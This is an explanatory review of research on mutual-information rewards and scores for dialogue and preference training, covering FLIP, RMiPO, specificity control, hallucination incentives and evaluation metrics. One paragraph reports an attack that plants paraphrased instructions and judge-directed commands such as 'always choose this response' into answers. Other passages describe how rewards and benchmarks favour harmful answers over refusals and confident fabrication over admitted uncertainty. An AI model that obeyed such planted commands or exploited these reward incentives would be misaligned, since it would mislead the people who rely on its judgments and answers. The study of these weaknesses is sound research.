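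| Model that supplied the reward | Average after training with a judge's rating | Average after training with FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.1 | 64.9 |

Averaged over the two reward models, FLIP gained about 2.5 points over the starting model and 1.0 over the judge. With the smaller reward model, the IFEval score rose from 75.4 to 81.3, but the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 44.9 to 43.1.

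This model copied its prompts less after training, even without a penalty for moving away from the original model, whereas DialoGPT learned parroting from a backward reward. The share of answers that repeated the full prompt fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, and partial repeats fell from 29.3% to 20.3%. Paraphrases of the prompt stayed at about 35%. Wang and colleagues argue that the inferring model summarises the whole answer, so a repeated prompt is just more text to summarise. Their instruction to the model not to stick too closely to the answer's phrasing may also help. They checked for copying after 400 training steps, so longer training could still produce it.

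They also tested a deliberate attack by inserting a paraphrase of the instruction, written by GPT-5-mini, into a rejected answer. For comparison, they inserted commands aimed at judges, such as one to always choose this response. Accuracy dropped, but FLIP remained the most accurate method at every model size. They didn't try an exact copy of the instruction, which they consider easy to detect. A filter for exact copies wouldn't catch a paraphrase, and they leave defences against this attack to future work.

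#### Refusals and one-word answers

Wang and colleagues left out two parts of RewardBench2 because FLIP doesn't suit them. One contains one-word answers, from which a model can't recover the question even if the answer is correct. For example, "blue" could answer questions about the sky, a flag or someone's favourite colour.

The other contains unsafe requests that a model should refuse. "I can't help with that" fits any such request, while a detailed harmful answer makes the request easy to infer, so FLIP would reward it. Wang and colleagues suggest reversing the reward for these prompts. But a developer would first have to identify them, and the reversed reward would favour vague refusals and answers on unrelated subjects over refusals that make clear what is being refused.

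### Relevance and popularity in preference training

FLIP rewards a model for answers that reveal their prompt. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, by Liao, Zheng and colleagues, introduces RMiPO, a method that uses mutual information less directly. People or another model still pick the better answer, and PMI only affects how strongly the model learns from each choice.

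The training data consist of a prompt S with a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B. The loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(R − γ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. R measures how much more probable the model finds A than B:

R = β [log p(A|S)/N_A − log p(B|S)/N_B]

N_A and N_B are the lengths of the answers, and β is 2. The margin γ is how far ahead A should be. Training weights each pair by 1 − σ(R − γ), so a pair gets more weight when the lead R falls short of the margin. SimPO, an earlier method, uses the same loss with one fixed margin for all pairs.

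Liao and colleagues want a different margin for each pair. The obvious signal is the difference in log-probability between the two answers, but Bayes' rule shows that it mixes two things:

log p(A|S) − log p(B|S) = [log p(S|A) − log p(S|B)] + [log p(A) − log p(B)]

The first bracket compares how relevant the answers are to the prompt, and the second how popular they are in general. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is popular, so it can look good by this measure without being relevant. The difference in PMI leaves only the first bracket:

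D = PMI(S, A) − PMI(S, B) = log p(S|A) − log p(S|B)

No backward model is necessary, because the model can score each answer with and without the prompt. The margin is then

γ = 0.3 + 1.3 × e^(−max(0, D))

It is 1.6 when the preferred answer is no more relevant than the rejected one and falls towards 0.3 as the preferred answer becomes more relevant. This is meant to put less effort into pairs the model can already tell apart.

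#### The effect on a generic answer

In the earlier example, "How old are you?", the reply "Twenty-five" has a PMI of 3.69 and "I don't know" has 0.22. If raters prefer "Twenty-five", D is 3.47 and the margin is 0.34. If they prefer "I don't know", D is −3.47 and the margin is 1.6. For a model that starts with R = 0, the weights are 0.58 and 0.83, respectively.

So when raters choose the generic reply, training pushes harder, and towards that reply. This assumes the margin is treated as a constant in each update, as in the paper's derivation. RMiPO removes popularity from the margin, but it doesn't correct ratings that favour familiar text and may even strengthen their influence.

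#### DPO's reference model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the most common method of this kind, compares the model with a reference model p₀, a frozen copy from before preference training. DPO replaces log p(A|S) with log [p(A|S)/p₀(A|S)] and does the same for B. Liao and colleagues claim that this cancels popularity. By Bayes' rule, the popularity of A now contributes log p(A) − log p₀(A), which is close to zero if the two models are similar. They say this explains why DPO is robust to generic answers.

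If the original model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.05 and "Twenty-five" a probability of 0.02, the generic reply starts with an advantage of log 2.5, or about 0.92, under plain likelihood, but with no advantage under DPO.

But the argument proves too much, because two similar models also agree about relevance, and that part cancels as well. Nor does an unbiased start mean unbiased answers. In theory, DPO ends with a model that gives each reply a probability proportional to

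p₀(T|S) × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward that the preferences imply. If the two replies have the same reward, "I don't know" stays 2.5 times as likely as "Twenty-five". The original popularity is still there in the output. Liao and colleagues didn't count generic answers before and after DPO, so the claim rests on the derivation alone.

#### Benchmark results

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference system. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won, corrected for answer length. SimPER is another method without a reference model, and it has no margin.

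| | Mistral-7B-Base | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Base | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPER | 22.4 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 48.5 |
| RMiPO | 22.3 | 38.1 | 25.2 | 49.1 |

RMiPO clearly beats DPO and SimPO on the two Instruct models, but it is never more than 0.6 points ahead of SimPER. On six other tests, including mathematics and expert knowledge, its average for Llama3-8B-Instruct was 24.9, compared with 24.6 for the next best method and 23.5 for DPO. Its memory use peaked at 62% of the graphics cards' capacity, compared with 82% for DPO, because it has no reference model to store.

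One experiment suggests that mutual information contributed only a small part of the gain. Liao and colleagues narrowed the margin's range from 0.3–1.6 to 1.0–1.2, which leaves PMI with little influence. The win rate fell from 38.1% to 36.9% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 49.1% to 47.5% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. RMiPO is nearly the same method as SimPO when the range is this narrow, yet it still beat SimPO's best results by 4.8 and 2.8 points. Most of its lead over SimPO therefore probably comes from other differences between the training runs.

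Llama's margins are consistent with this. After training, they clustered around 1.4, which by the formula corresponds to a PMI difference of only 0.17 nats. By the model's estimate, then, the preferred answer in a typical pair was barely more relevant than the rejected one. Mistral's margins clustered around 0.4, a PMI difference of about 2.6 nats. Both margins are close to the best fixed margins that earlier work had found for SimPO by trial and error, so PMI may be useful mainly for avoiding that search.

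## When the specific reply is worse than the safe one

The scores and rewards described so far favour replies that fit one context better than others. But a speaker who doesn't know the answer to a question can only give a specific reply by guessing, in which case the safe reply may be better.

### Grice's maxims and "I don't know"

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) describes conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to follow certain maxims. The maxim of Quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires. The maxims of Quality forbid saying what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. The other maxims are those of Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear, brief and orderly).

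"I don't know" breaks the maxim of Quantity only if the speaker could have said more. Khayrallah and Sedoc include this condition when they call the reply a violation.

Grice's maxims of Quantity and Quality can conflict. In his example, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." The traveller needs the name of the town, but if the speaker doesn't know it, naming one would break the maxim against saying things without enough evidence. Grice thinks a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than one who says something he believes to be false. A confident guess is less serious than a lie, but it can also send the traveller to the wrong town.

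The traveller can also infer from the vague answer that the speaker doesn't know which town it is, since he would otherwise have named it. "I don't know" allows the same inference, but only if the speaker gives real answers when he has them. If a chatbot says it to everyone, the traveller learns nothing from it. So "I don't know" is useful when it depends on what the speaker knows, but PMI measures only how much it depends on the question.

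### Four replies to one question

Suppose someone whose mother comes from London is asked "Where does your mother come from?" The probabilities below are invented.

| Reply | Probability after the question | Prior probability | PMI | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" (generic) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 | −1.39 |
| "London" (specific and true) | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 3.69 | **−0.11** |
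| "Leicester" (specific and false) | 0.002 | 0.00002 | **4.61** | −0.80 |
| "I play the piano" (specific and off-topic) | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | −2.30 | −6.91 |

PMI separates the off-topic reply from the others, because the question makes it less likely, and separates the generic reply from the two cities. But it ranks "Leicester", which is false, above "London", which is true, because "Leicester" is so rare in other conversations. At λ = 0.5 "London" comes first, but only because more people's mothers come from London. If this speaker's mother came from Leicester, "London" would still come first, and it would be false.

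The scores can reflect the truth if the forward model has some evidence of it. Suppose the speaker has already said that their mother is from London, which raises the probability of "London" to 0.9 and lowers that of "Leicester" to 0.0001. Their PMIs are then 7.50 and 1.61. But the forward model's probabilities already rank the true reply first, and subtracting the prior adds no evidence about which reply is true.

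If the speaker doesn't know, "I don't know" is the right reply. It scores lowest of the three on-topic replies in both columns, although it would rank first by likelihood alone.

### How much specificity people want

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, varied the specificity of a chatbot and had people talk to each version. The chatbot learned from 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people playing characters with short invented biographies. During beam search, each possible next word w got the score

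log p(w | context, reply so far) + weight × rarity(w)

The rarity of a word w is log(R/c), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where R is the number of replies in the data and c is the number that contain w. This is close to MMI-antiLM with a language model that scores each word in isolation.

More than 100 crowd workers chatted with each version for six turns and answered questions on a scale of 1 to 4. All the versions in the table also had a penalty on repetition. The last row gives the word rarity of recorded human replies and the ratings for chats between two people.

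| Weight on rare words | Average rarity | Engaging | Interesting | Fluent | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.111 | 2.41 | 2.35 | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| −4 | 0.150 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| 0 | 0.177 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.53 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 0.212 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.45 | 3.54 |
| 6 | 0.255 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 0.404 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 2.87 |
| Human | 0.212 | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.68 |

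Engagingness was highest at a weight of 4, where the chatbot's words were about as rare as those in human replies. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the rise from 2.82 to 2.96 is weak evidence of an improvement, but the large drop at 8 is clear. Fluency and sense fell with every increase in the weight above 0. Penalizing repetition helped far more than specificity did, raising engagingness from 2.29 to 2.82.

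A chatbot's replies to "Yes, I'm studying law at the moment" became incoherent as the weight on rare words increased. With no weight, it said that law sounded like a lot of fun. At a weight of 3, it also asked how long the person had been studying. At 7, it answered "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produced a string of rare words from several languages.

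People's preferences also depended on the question See and colleagues asked. When other workers read two conversations and chose the more interesting speaker, they preferred the version with a weight of 4 to the one with no weight in 75.5% of comparisons, and the version with a weight of 6 to the one with no weight in 84.1%. A developer who asked only about interest would therefore have chosen a weight of 6, although its replies made less sense.

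Rewarding relevance didn't help either. See and colleagues added a bonus for words similar in meaning to the user's last message. When they checked 100 examples themselves, they found that a moderate bonus made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user. But the crowd workers rated this version slightly worse at listening (3.13 against 3.21) and clearly worse at making sense (3.41 against 3.70). See and colleagues suspect that, compared with themselves, the workers minded slightly nonsensical replies more and generic, unrelated ones less.

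A chatbot can also learn during training to reply at different levels of specificity, which is less disruptive than pushing rare words into a finished model's output. In *Learning to Control the Specificity in Neural Response Generation*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained a network on 3.8 million exchanges from Weibo, a Chinese social network. They labelled each training reply by the rarity of its rarest word, from 0 for the most general to 1 for the most specific, and could then request replies at any level from the trained network. Three annotators judged the replies to 300 messages.

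| | Informative | Usable but trivial | Irrelevant or ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 29.3% | 25.3% | 45.4% |
| MMI-bidi | 30.4% | 24.9% | 44.8% |
| Specificity 0 | 14.3% | 46.4% | 39.3% |
| Specificity 0.5 | 20.6% | 40.2% | 39.2% |
| Specificity 1 | 42.5% | 14.3% | 43.2% |

Raising the setting from 0.5 to 1 doubled the share of informative replies and increased the share of unusable ones by only four percentage points. With the annotators' labels worth 2, 1 and 0 points, the average score was 0.81 at 0.5 and 0.99 at 1. The middle setting, 0.5, would score higher only if each unusable reply lost more than about 4.4 points instead of scoring 0. Its replies overlapped most with the recorded human ones, though, so people on Weibo weren't as specific as possible either.

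Zhang, Guo and colleagues note that people vary how specific they are, giving detail on familiar topics and saying "I don't know" on others. In *Data Distillation for Controlling Specificity in Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) had already tried to imitate this. They trained several models at different levels of specificity and used reinforcement learning to choose among them for each message. They report that this produced better and more interesting replies than the original model did.

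Specificity did more harm in *Linguistically-Informed Specificity and Semantic Plausibility for Dialogue Generation* (Ko, Durrett and Li, 2019). The paper's network learned to control several kinds of specificity, including word rarity and level of detail, along with relevance to the message. Five judges rated replies to 250 messages for informativeness and relevance on a scale of 1 to 5. They also judged, without seeing the message, whether someone could reasonably say each reply.

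| | Informative | On topic | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PersonaChat** | | | |
| Ordinary model | 3.01 | 2.84 | 86.9% |
| Relevance control | 2.71 | 3.16 | 90.0% |
| Relevance and specificity control | 3.31 | 2.92 | 65.2% |
| The same, re-ranked for plausibility | 3.39 | 3.45 | 71.7% |
| MMI-antiLM | 2.79 | 3.23 | 79.0% |
| **Film subtitles** | | | |
| Ordinary model | 3.10 | 3.18 | 82.4% |
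| Relevance control | 2.59 | 3.25 | 90.0% |
| Relevance and specificity control | 3.29 | 3.40 | 72.4% |
| The same, re-ranked for plausibility | 3.53 | 3.39 | 76.0% |
| MMI-antiLM | 3.29 | 3.07 | 90.4% |

Adding specificity control raised informativeness by 0.6 or 0.7 points but reduced the share of plausible replies by 25 percentage points on PersonaChat and 18 on subtitles. Ko and colleagues read 200 of the specific PersonaChat replies and found about a third implausible. One speaker, for example, claimed to be a millionaire but wasn't sure about affording a babysitter. Longer replies have more room for contradictions, and rare words appear too seldom in training for the network to learn to use them well. Filtering generic replies out of the training data caused a similar loss of coherence.

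Ko and colleagues recovered some of the lost plausibility by generating 15 candidates per message and re-ranking them with classifiers trained to recognise human replies in which a word or phrase had been swapped. This raised plausibility by 4 to 7 points and also made the replies more informative. On subtitles, MMI-antiLM matched the specific model's informativeness without its loss of plausibility, but on PersonaChat it was less informative than the ordinary model.

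None of these studies measured whether the replies were true. For characters with invented biographies and for casual reactions on social media, there is often no fact to check. The studies measured how much nonsense extra specificity produces, so a fluent but false reply could have received the highest score.

### Specific answers about unknown people

Larger language models write fluently, so falsehood is a more important risk than disfluency. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tests whether models become less specific when they lack knowledge. A person who knows little about the cyclist Allan Peiper can still call him an Australian, a cyclist or simply a person. The paper calls this move to a safer, more general description a Gricean retreat.

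Srinivas and colleagues tested eight kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces and companies' headquarters, with 4,492 examples. Each example is an unfinished sentence such as "Allan Peiper was born in". They also made versions with invented names of a similar background, and wrote vague endings such as "his hometown" and "a region in his country". They used the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public collection of text. In samples for each kind of fact, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times in that collection, and the median invented name occurred at most twice.

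The models' internal activations differed between real and invented names. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, a simple classifier that used the activations at the end of a name could separate the two with an AUROC above 90%, meaning that, given one real and one invented name, it scored the real one higher more than nine times out of ten. A second classifier could predict from the activations just before the ending whether the model was about to write something specific or vague.

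But the 1.4-billion and 12-billion-parameter models both mostly wrote specific endings, whether the name was real or invented. With an invented name there is no correct place to give, so a specific ending was usually a fabrication. Srinivas and colleagues used another language model to label the endings, and its labels matched those of human annotators 90.8% of the time.

A model might name a place only because its first word committed it to one. Srinivas and colleagues therefore also measured the probability each model assigned to ready-made endings. The smaller models gave higher probability to the correct vague endings, while the larger ones favored the specific endings, even for invented names. The preference for specific endings grew with model size and with the amount of background in the sentence. The researchers suggest that small models can't store many rare names, and that large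 ones have learned how specific Wikipedia and news articles usually are.

These results don't show that current assistants behave the same way, because the Pythia models are trained only to predict text. Sentences that begin "X was born in" nearly always continue with a place or a date, so a specific ending is a good prediction even when the model has no information about X. Some of the vague alternatives are also unnatural, since hardly anyone writes that a man was born in his hometown.

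A score that rewards specificity would still push such a model in the wrong direction. Suppose "Victoria" completes 0.3% of these sentences overall, but 3% when the invented name sounds Australian. Its PMI with the name is then 2.30, while a vague ending that is equally likely after any name has a PMI of zero. The score counteracted the 2015 dialogue models' preference for generic replies, but here it would add to a preference for specific ones.

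PMI might be more useful as a threshold. If the model has learned that Peiper comes from Victoria and gives that ending a probability of 40%, the PMI is 4.89. A system could then name a place only when the PMI is above some value between 2.30 and 4.89. But the plain probabilities of 3% and 40% also distinguish the two cases, so it isn't clear that PMI would add anything.

### Rewarding a well-placed "I don't know"

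The best argument for rewarding specificity is that a system can otherwise avoid all errors by never answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but fails at the basic task of modelling language. They also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. A model that can say many different things may therefore have to make some false statements. The Weibo results suggest that this trade-off is worthwhile in casual conversation, where a wrong detail does little harm.

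For factual questions, though, most benchmarks already reward specific guesses. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam with no penalty for guessing. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain, and the guesses tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

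Softer grading doesn't necessarily remove the incentive. WildBench scores answers to real users' requests out of 10, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), its rubric implies a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor fabrications. Human raters often prefer confident answers too, and reward models learn this preference from their ratings. Adding a reward for mutual information would strengthen it, much as FLIP would favour harmful answers over refusals.

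Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty. In Grice's example, the best answer depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose the speaker is 50% sure that the traveller's friend lives in Nice and 95% sure that the friend lives somewhere in the South of France. The correct town is worth 1 point to the traveller, the correct region 0.4, and "I don't know" 0. The table gives the expected value of each answer.

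| Cost of a wrong answer | "Nice" | "Somewhere in the South of France" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.50** | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.00 | **0.33** | 0 |
| 10 | −4.50 | −0.12 | **0** |

Each of the three answers is best at one of these levels of error severity. PMI can't determine which is best, because it includes neither the severity of an error nor the probability that the answer is true.

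To choose between a specific reply and a safe one, a system would need a reasonable estimate of its own chance of being right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises evidence that larger models' confidence is fairly accurate on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The Pythia classifiers also suggest that the information needed for such an estimate is available, though Srinivas and colleagues have not yet used it to change what a model writes.

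Van der Poel and colleagues' summariser used uncertainty in the opposite way, subtracting a word's general probability only when the model's uncertainty was high. That is reasonable for a summary, because the right word is in the article and the subtraction makes the model more likely to choose it. When the context doesn't contain the answer and the model never learned it, the same subtraction makes a specific guess more likely, even though a safe reply would be better.

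## Measuring generic replies, and mutual information as an evaluation score

Many of the comparisons so far rely on distinct-n and BLEU, neither of which uses the context directly. Shuffling a system's replies so that each one answered the wrong message would not change its distinct-n score. BLEU depends on the context only through the reference replies that people wrote for it. Newer scores include the context, and several of them are forms of mutual information.

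### Distinct-n and the amount of text

Distinct-n falls as a system writes more, because a repeated n-gram adds to the total but not to the number of different n-grams. Suppose a chatbot uses 100 different words equally often and in random order. Its first 100 words include about 63 different ones on average, for a distinct-1 of 0.63. Its first 1,000 words include practically all 100, for a distinct-1 of 0.10, although the chatbot hasn't changed. Psychologists had the same problem when they used the ratio of different words to total words to measure the vocabulary of children with communication disorders.

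Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, found the same fall in film subtitles. They took sets of 2,000 sentences of equal length, and the score dropped sharply as the sentences got longer. A developer can therefore raise distinct-n just by making replies shorter. Their remedy divides the number of different words by the number that a random text of the same size would contain:

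adjusted distinct-1 = N / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C])

N is the number of different words, C the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. If a text consists of C random draws from the vocabulary, it misses any particular word with probability (1 − 1/V)^C, so the denominator, the expected number of different words, is V[1 − (1 − 1/V)^C].

With V = 100, the example chatbot gets an adjusted score of 1 for both amounts of text. But Liu and colleagues recommend a common vocabulary size such as 30,522, and the score then still falls from 0.63 to 0.10, because a random text of 1,000 words would repeat very few words. The correction matters only when the text is long compared with the vocabulary size, as in their tests, which had over 50,000 words per system. With far more text than that, the denominator levels off at V, and the score can only rise as a system writes more. Comparisons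 therefore still need similar amounts of text.

Nonsense scores high on both versions. A thousand words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 30,522 would include about 984 different ones, for a distinct-1 of 0.98. The adjusted score of random words is 1 by construction. The strings of rare words that See and colleagues' chatbot produced at its highest setting would also score high.

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues had crowd workers rate the diversity of replies from ten dialogue methods, in sets of 15 replies. The adjusted score matched the workers' ranking of the methods more closely than the original score did, with the rank correlation rising from 0.42 to 0.62 on DailyDialog and from 0.62 to 0.65 on subtitles. But ten methods is a small sample, and the workers were asked to make the same allowance for length as the new formula. Their instructions told them not to count different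 words, because new words are harder to add in longer sentences.

### Why a chatbot can beat people on BLEU

On 6,000 Reddit contexts, DialoGPT with beam search had a slightly higher BLEU score than people did. The gap was wider in a second Reddit test with 2,208 contexts, where DialoGPT scored 6.05% and people scored 3.13%. The human score in that test came from comparing one of the six human replies to each context with the other five.

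Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the number of acceptable replies to one message. Suppose someone writes "I'm moving to Leeds next month", and the reference replies are "Good luck with the move!", "Good luck, where will you live?" and "Have you found a job there?" A fourth person's reply, "My sister hated it", shares no words with them. "Good luck there!" shares all its words with them, although it is much less informative. A model trained to predict the next turn tends to use wording that many people would use, while each person writes one particular reply. A reply with a high BLEU score is therefore typical, but not necessarily better than an unusual one.

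NIST, a variant of BLEU, gives more weight to matching phrases that carry more information. People scored higher than DialoGPT on the 6,000 contexts, 4.25 to 3.5, but DialoGPT still scored higher in the second test, 2.97 to 2.65. Weighting the matches helps, but a good reply still gets no credit if nobody else wrote a similar one.

### Sensibleness and specificity

Human raters can judge a reply without a reference reply. Adiwardana and colleagues had raters judge replies from Meena, GenericBot and other chatbots. A reply counted as sensible only if nothing in it was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. Only a sensible reply could also count as specific to its context, so a reply made of random words counted as neither.

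The final score is the average of the two percentages, 35% for GenericBot and 51% for DialoGPT. In a second kind of test, people chatted freely with each chatbot or with another person, and crowd workers labelled the replies.

| | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% |

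Meena averaged 79%. A quarter of the human turns weren't specific, which Adiwardana and colleagues put down to passing lapses in ideas, interest or knowledge. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a more humanlike chatbot. For example, a chatbot that was sensible and specific in 90% of its turns would have a higher average than people, although it would be less sensible than they are.

Specificity is also harder to judge than sensibleness. On the fixed set of conversations, raters agreed on sensibleness 76% of the time and on specificity 66% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Single labels are unreliable, but averages over hundreds of replies are steadier. Repeating the evaluation of one model seven times gave averages with a standard deviation of only 1 or 2 percentage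 points.

Across versions of Meena that chose replies in the same way, perplexity explained 93% of the variation in the average score from free chats. Models that predicted human replies better were more sensible and more specific. This supports the view that likelihood does less harm as a training objective than as a rule for picking the single best reply.

Ratings of single replies can still mislead. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, collected new ratings for some of the same conversations. Meena's single replies scored higher than the human ones for specificity (2.74 to 2.56 out of 3) and overall (4.19 to 3.85 out of 5). When raters judged whole conversations, the humans scored higher, 4.60 to 4.11. Specificity contributed only about 10% to the overall impression of a reply, compared with 18% for relevance and 16% for interest.

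### FED: predicting the user's next remark

Mehri and Eskenazi wanted an automatic score that needed neither raters nor reference replies. Their method, FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog), uses DialoGPT to predict how a user would react. If a reply is interesting, "Wow! Very interesting." should be a likely next remark, and "That's really boring." an unlikely one. The score is

Σ log p(positive remark | S, T) − Σ log p(negative remark | S, T)

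where the sums run over a few hand-written remarks for each quality. There are eight qualities for single replies, including interest, relevance and specificity, and ten for whole conversations.

For most of the single-reply qualities, including specificity, DialoGPT gets the reply without the earlier conversation, so the formula has no S. Raters, however, judged whether the reply was specific to the conversation. The score can therefore identify detailed replies, but not whether the detail fits the conversation.

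Negative remarks work better than positive ones, because people complain about an irrelevant reply but seldom praise a relevant one. *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022) ranked possible remarks by how well their likelihood correlated with the overall ratings in the same data, and the ten best were all negative. "Not really relevant here." reached a correlation of 0.48 for single replies, compared with 0.209 for FED's overall score. Choosing and testing remarks on the same ratings inflates the best remark's correlation, but that wouldn't by itself explain why all ten were negative.

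### C-PMI: a four-term version of FED

Ren, Sidhu and colleagues (2023), in *C-PMI*, replaced FED's likelihoods with conditional pointwise mutual information. For a follow-up remark h, it is

C-PMI(S, T | h) = log p(S, T, h) + log p(h) − log p(S, h) − log p(T, h)

where p(S, T, h) is the probability of the context, the reply and the remark in sequence. This is the PMI of the context and the reply when the remark is taken as given. Ren and colleagues reason that if it is high, the connection between context and reply does little to explain the remark. They therefore treat a high value as FED treats an unlikely remark, so it counts against a positive remark and in favour of a negative one.

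Most of what makes the formula look like a direct test for generic replies can cancel out of the final score. By the rules of probability, C-PMI equals the ordinary PMI of S and T plus terms that involve h. The final score subtracts the values for positive remarks from those for negative ones. If there are equally many of each, the ordinary PMI cancels, and only the differences between the remarks remain.

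The computed values aren't true PMIs either, because Ren and colleagues divide each of the four log-probabilities by the length of its text. Suppose the context has 20 words with a log-probability of −3 each, the reply has 5 words at −2 and the remark 5 words at −4, and none of the three affects the others. The true C-PMI is then zero:

−90 − 20 + 80 + 30 = 0

With averages per word, it comes out at

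−3 − 4 + 3.2 + 3 = −0.8

Averaging keeps long texts from dominating the sum, but the result now depends on the lengths of the three texts and on how predictable each one is by itself.

The table shows rank correlations with human ratings. Ren and colleagues report 455 rated replies, while Mehri and Eskenazi describe three replies from each of 124 conversations, or 372. All three columns use the 762-million-parameter DialoGPT.

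| | FED, as first published | FED, as re-run by Ren and colleagues | FED with C-PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.408 | 0.325 | 0.482 |
| Engaging | 0.318 | 0.176 | 0.370 |
| Specific | 0.267 | 0.230 | 0.287 |
| Relevant | 0.152 | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Correct | 0.133 | 0.159 | 0.176 |
| Appropriate | 0.155 | 0.077 | 0.181 |
| Understandable | 0.111 | 0.060 | 0.111 |
| Fluent | 0.224 | 0.015 | 0.176 |
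| Average | 0.221 | 0.147 | 0.239 |

The paper reports a 62.6% gain in the average for C-PMI over the re-run of FED. The gain over the figures that Mehri and Eskenazi first published is about 8%. Neither comparison is perfect, because the two versions of FED may differ in how much of the conversation they include or how they prepare the ratings.

Among the qualities that bear on generic replies, the correlation for engagement rose most over the re-run, from 0.176 to 0.370, followed by interest, from 0.325 to 0.482. Specificity rose only from 0.230 to 0.287, and relevance fell from 0.134 to 0.128. A correlation based on about 400 replies is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way, so the changes in specificity and relevance may be noise. C-PMI seems to help more with judging how lively a reply is than how well it fits the context, even though its formula measures the connection between reply and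 context. It takes about twice as long to compute as FED.

### PMIScore: real and mismatched pairs

*PMIScore* (Guo, Huang and Kong, 2026) estimates the PMI of context and reply to measure engagement, without computing the probability of any text. In the paper's example, one person says that a presentation was a disaster and the other answers that the traffic was awful. The context makes that answer less likely, so its PMI is negative, while "I know how you feel" fits so many contexts that its PMI is near zero.

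The method learns from real pairs of context and reply, and from mismatched pairs that combine a context with a reply from elsewhere. A language model turns each pair into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A small network with three layers then turns the embedding into a score s. The language model stays fixed, and training adjusts only the small network to minimise

loss = −(average of s over real pairs − average of e^s over mismatched pairs)

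The first part raises the scores of real pairs, and the second lowers the scores of mismatched pairs. The second part grows exponentially, so the network can't give every pair a high score.

The best possible score is the PMI. A given pair occurs among real pairs with probability p(S, T) and among randomly mismatched ones with probability p(S) × p(T). Its contribution to the quantity in brackets is

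p(S, T) × s − p(S) × p(T) × e^s

This is highest where its derivative is zero, which is where

e^s = p(S, T) / [p(S) × p(T)]

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the PMI. In the earlier age example, the question has a probability of 0.001 among all contexts, and "Twenty-five" has a probability of 0.02 as a reply to it and 0.0005 across all contexts. The pair therefore makes up 0.00002 of real pairs and 0.0000005 of mismatched ones. The ratio is 40, so the best score is log 40, or 3.69, as before.

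This proof requires the mismatched replies to be drawn at random from all conversations. In the tests on real dialogue, some came from the same conversation. The share is 10% according to the main text but one in four according to the appendix. Such replies are often on the right topic, so the network learns to weight topic less than PMI does. The resulting score is no longer exactly PMI, though it may be more useful.

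#### Tests with known PMI

Guo and colleagues first built artificial data from 20 contexts and 20 replies, combined with known probabilities, and had a language model paraphrase each sentence. They compared PMIScore with several alternatives. The closest, MINE, trains the same network with a loss that doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount, so it can learn the right order of the pairs but not the absolute level of their PMI.

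The results follow that pattern. In data where each context had its own matching reply, and with embeddings from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the two methods ranked pairs almost equally well, with correlations of 0.659 and 0.637 with true PMI. But PMIScore was typically off by 1.3 nats and MINE by 2.8. When contexts and replies were unrelated, making the true PMI zero, PMIScore was still off by about 0.5 nats, enough to hide the difference between a PMI of zero and the 0.22 of "I don't know" in the age example. The data also had only 20 replies, none of them like the garbled string, whose tiny probability makes PMI hard to estimate.

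#### Tests with human ratings

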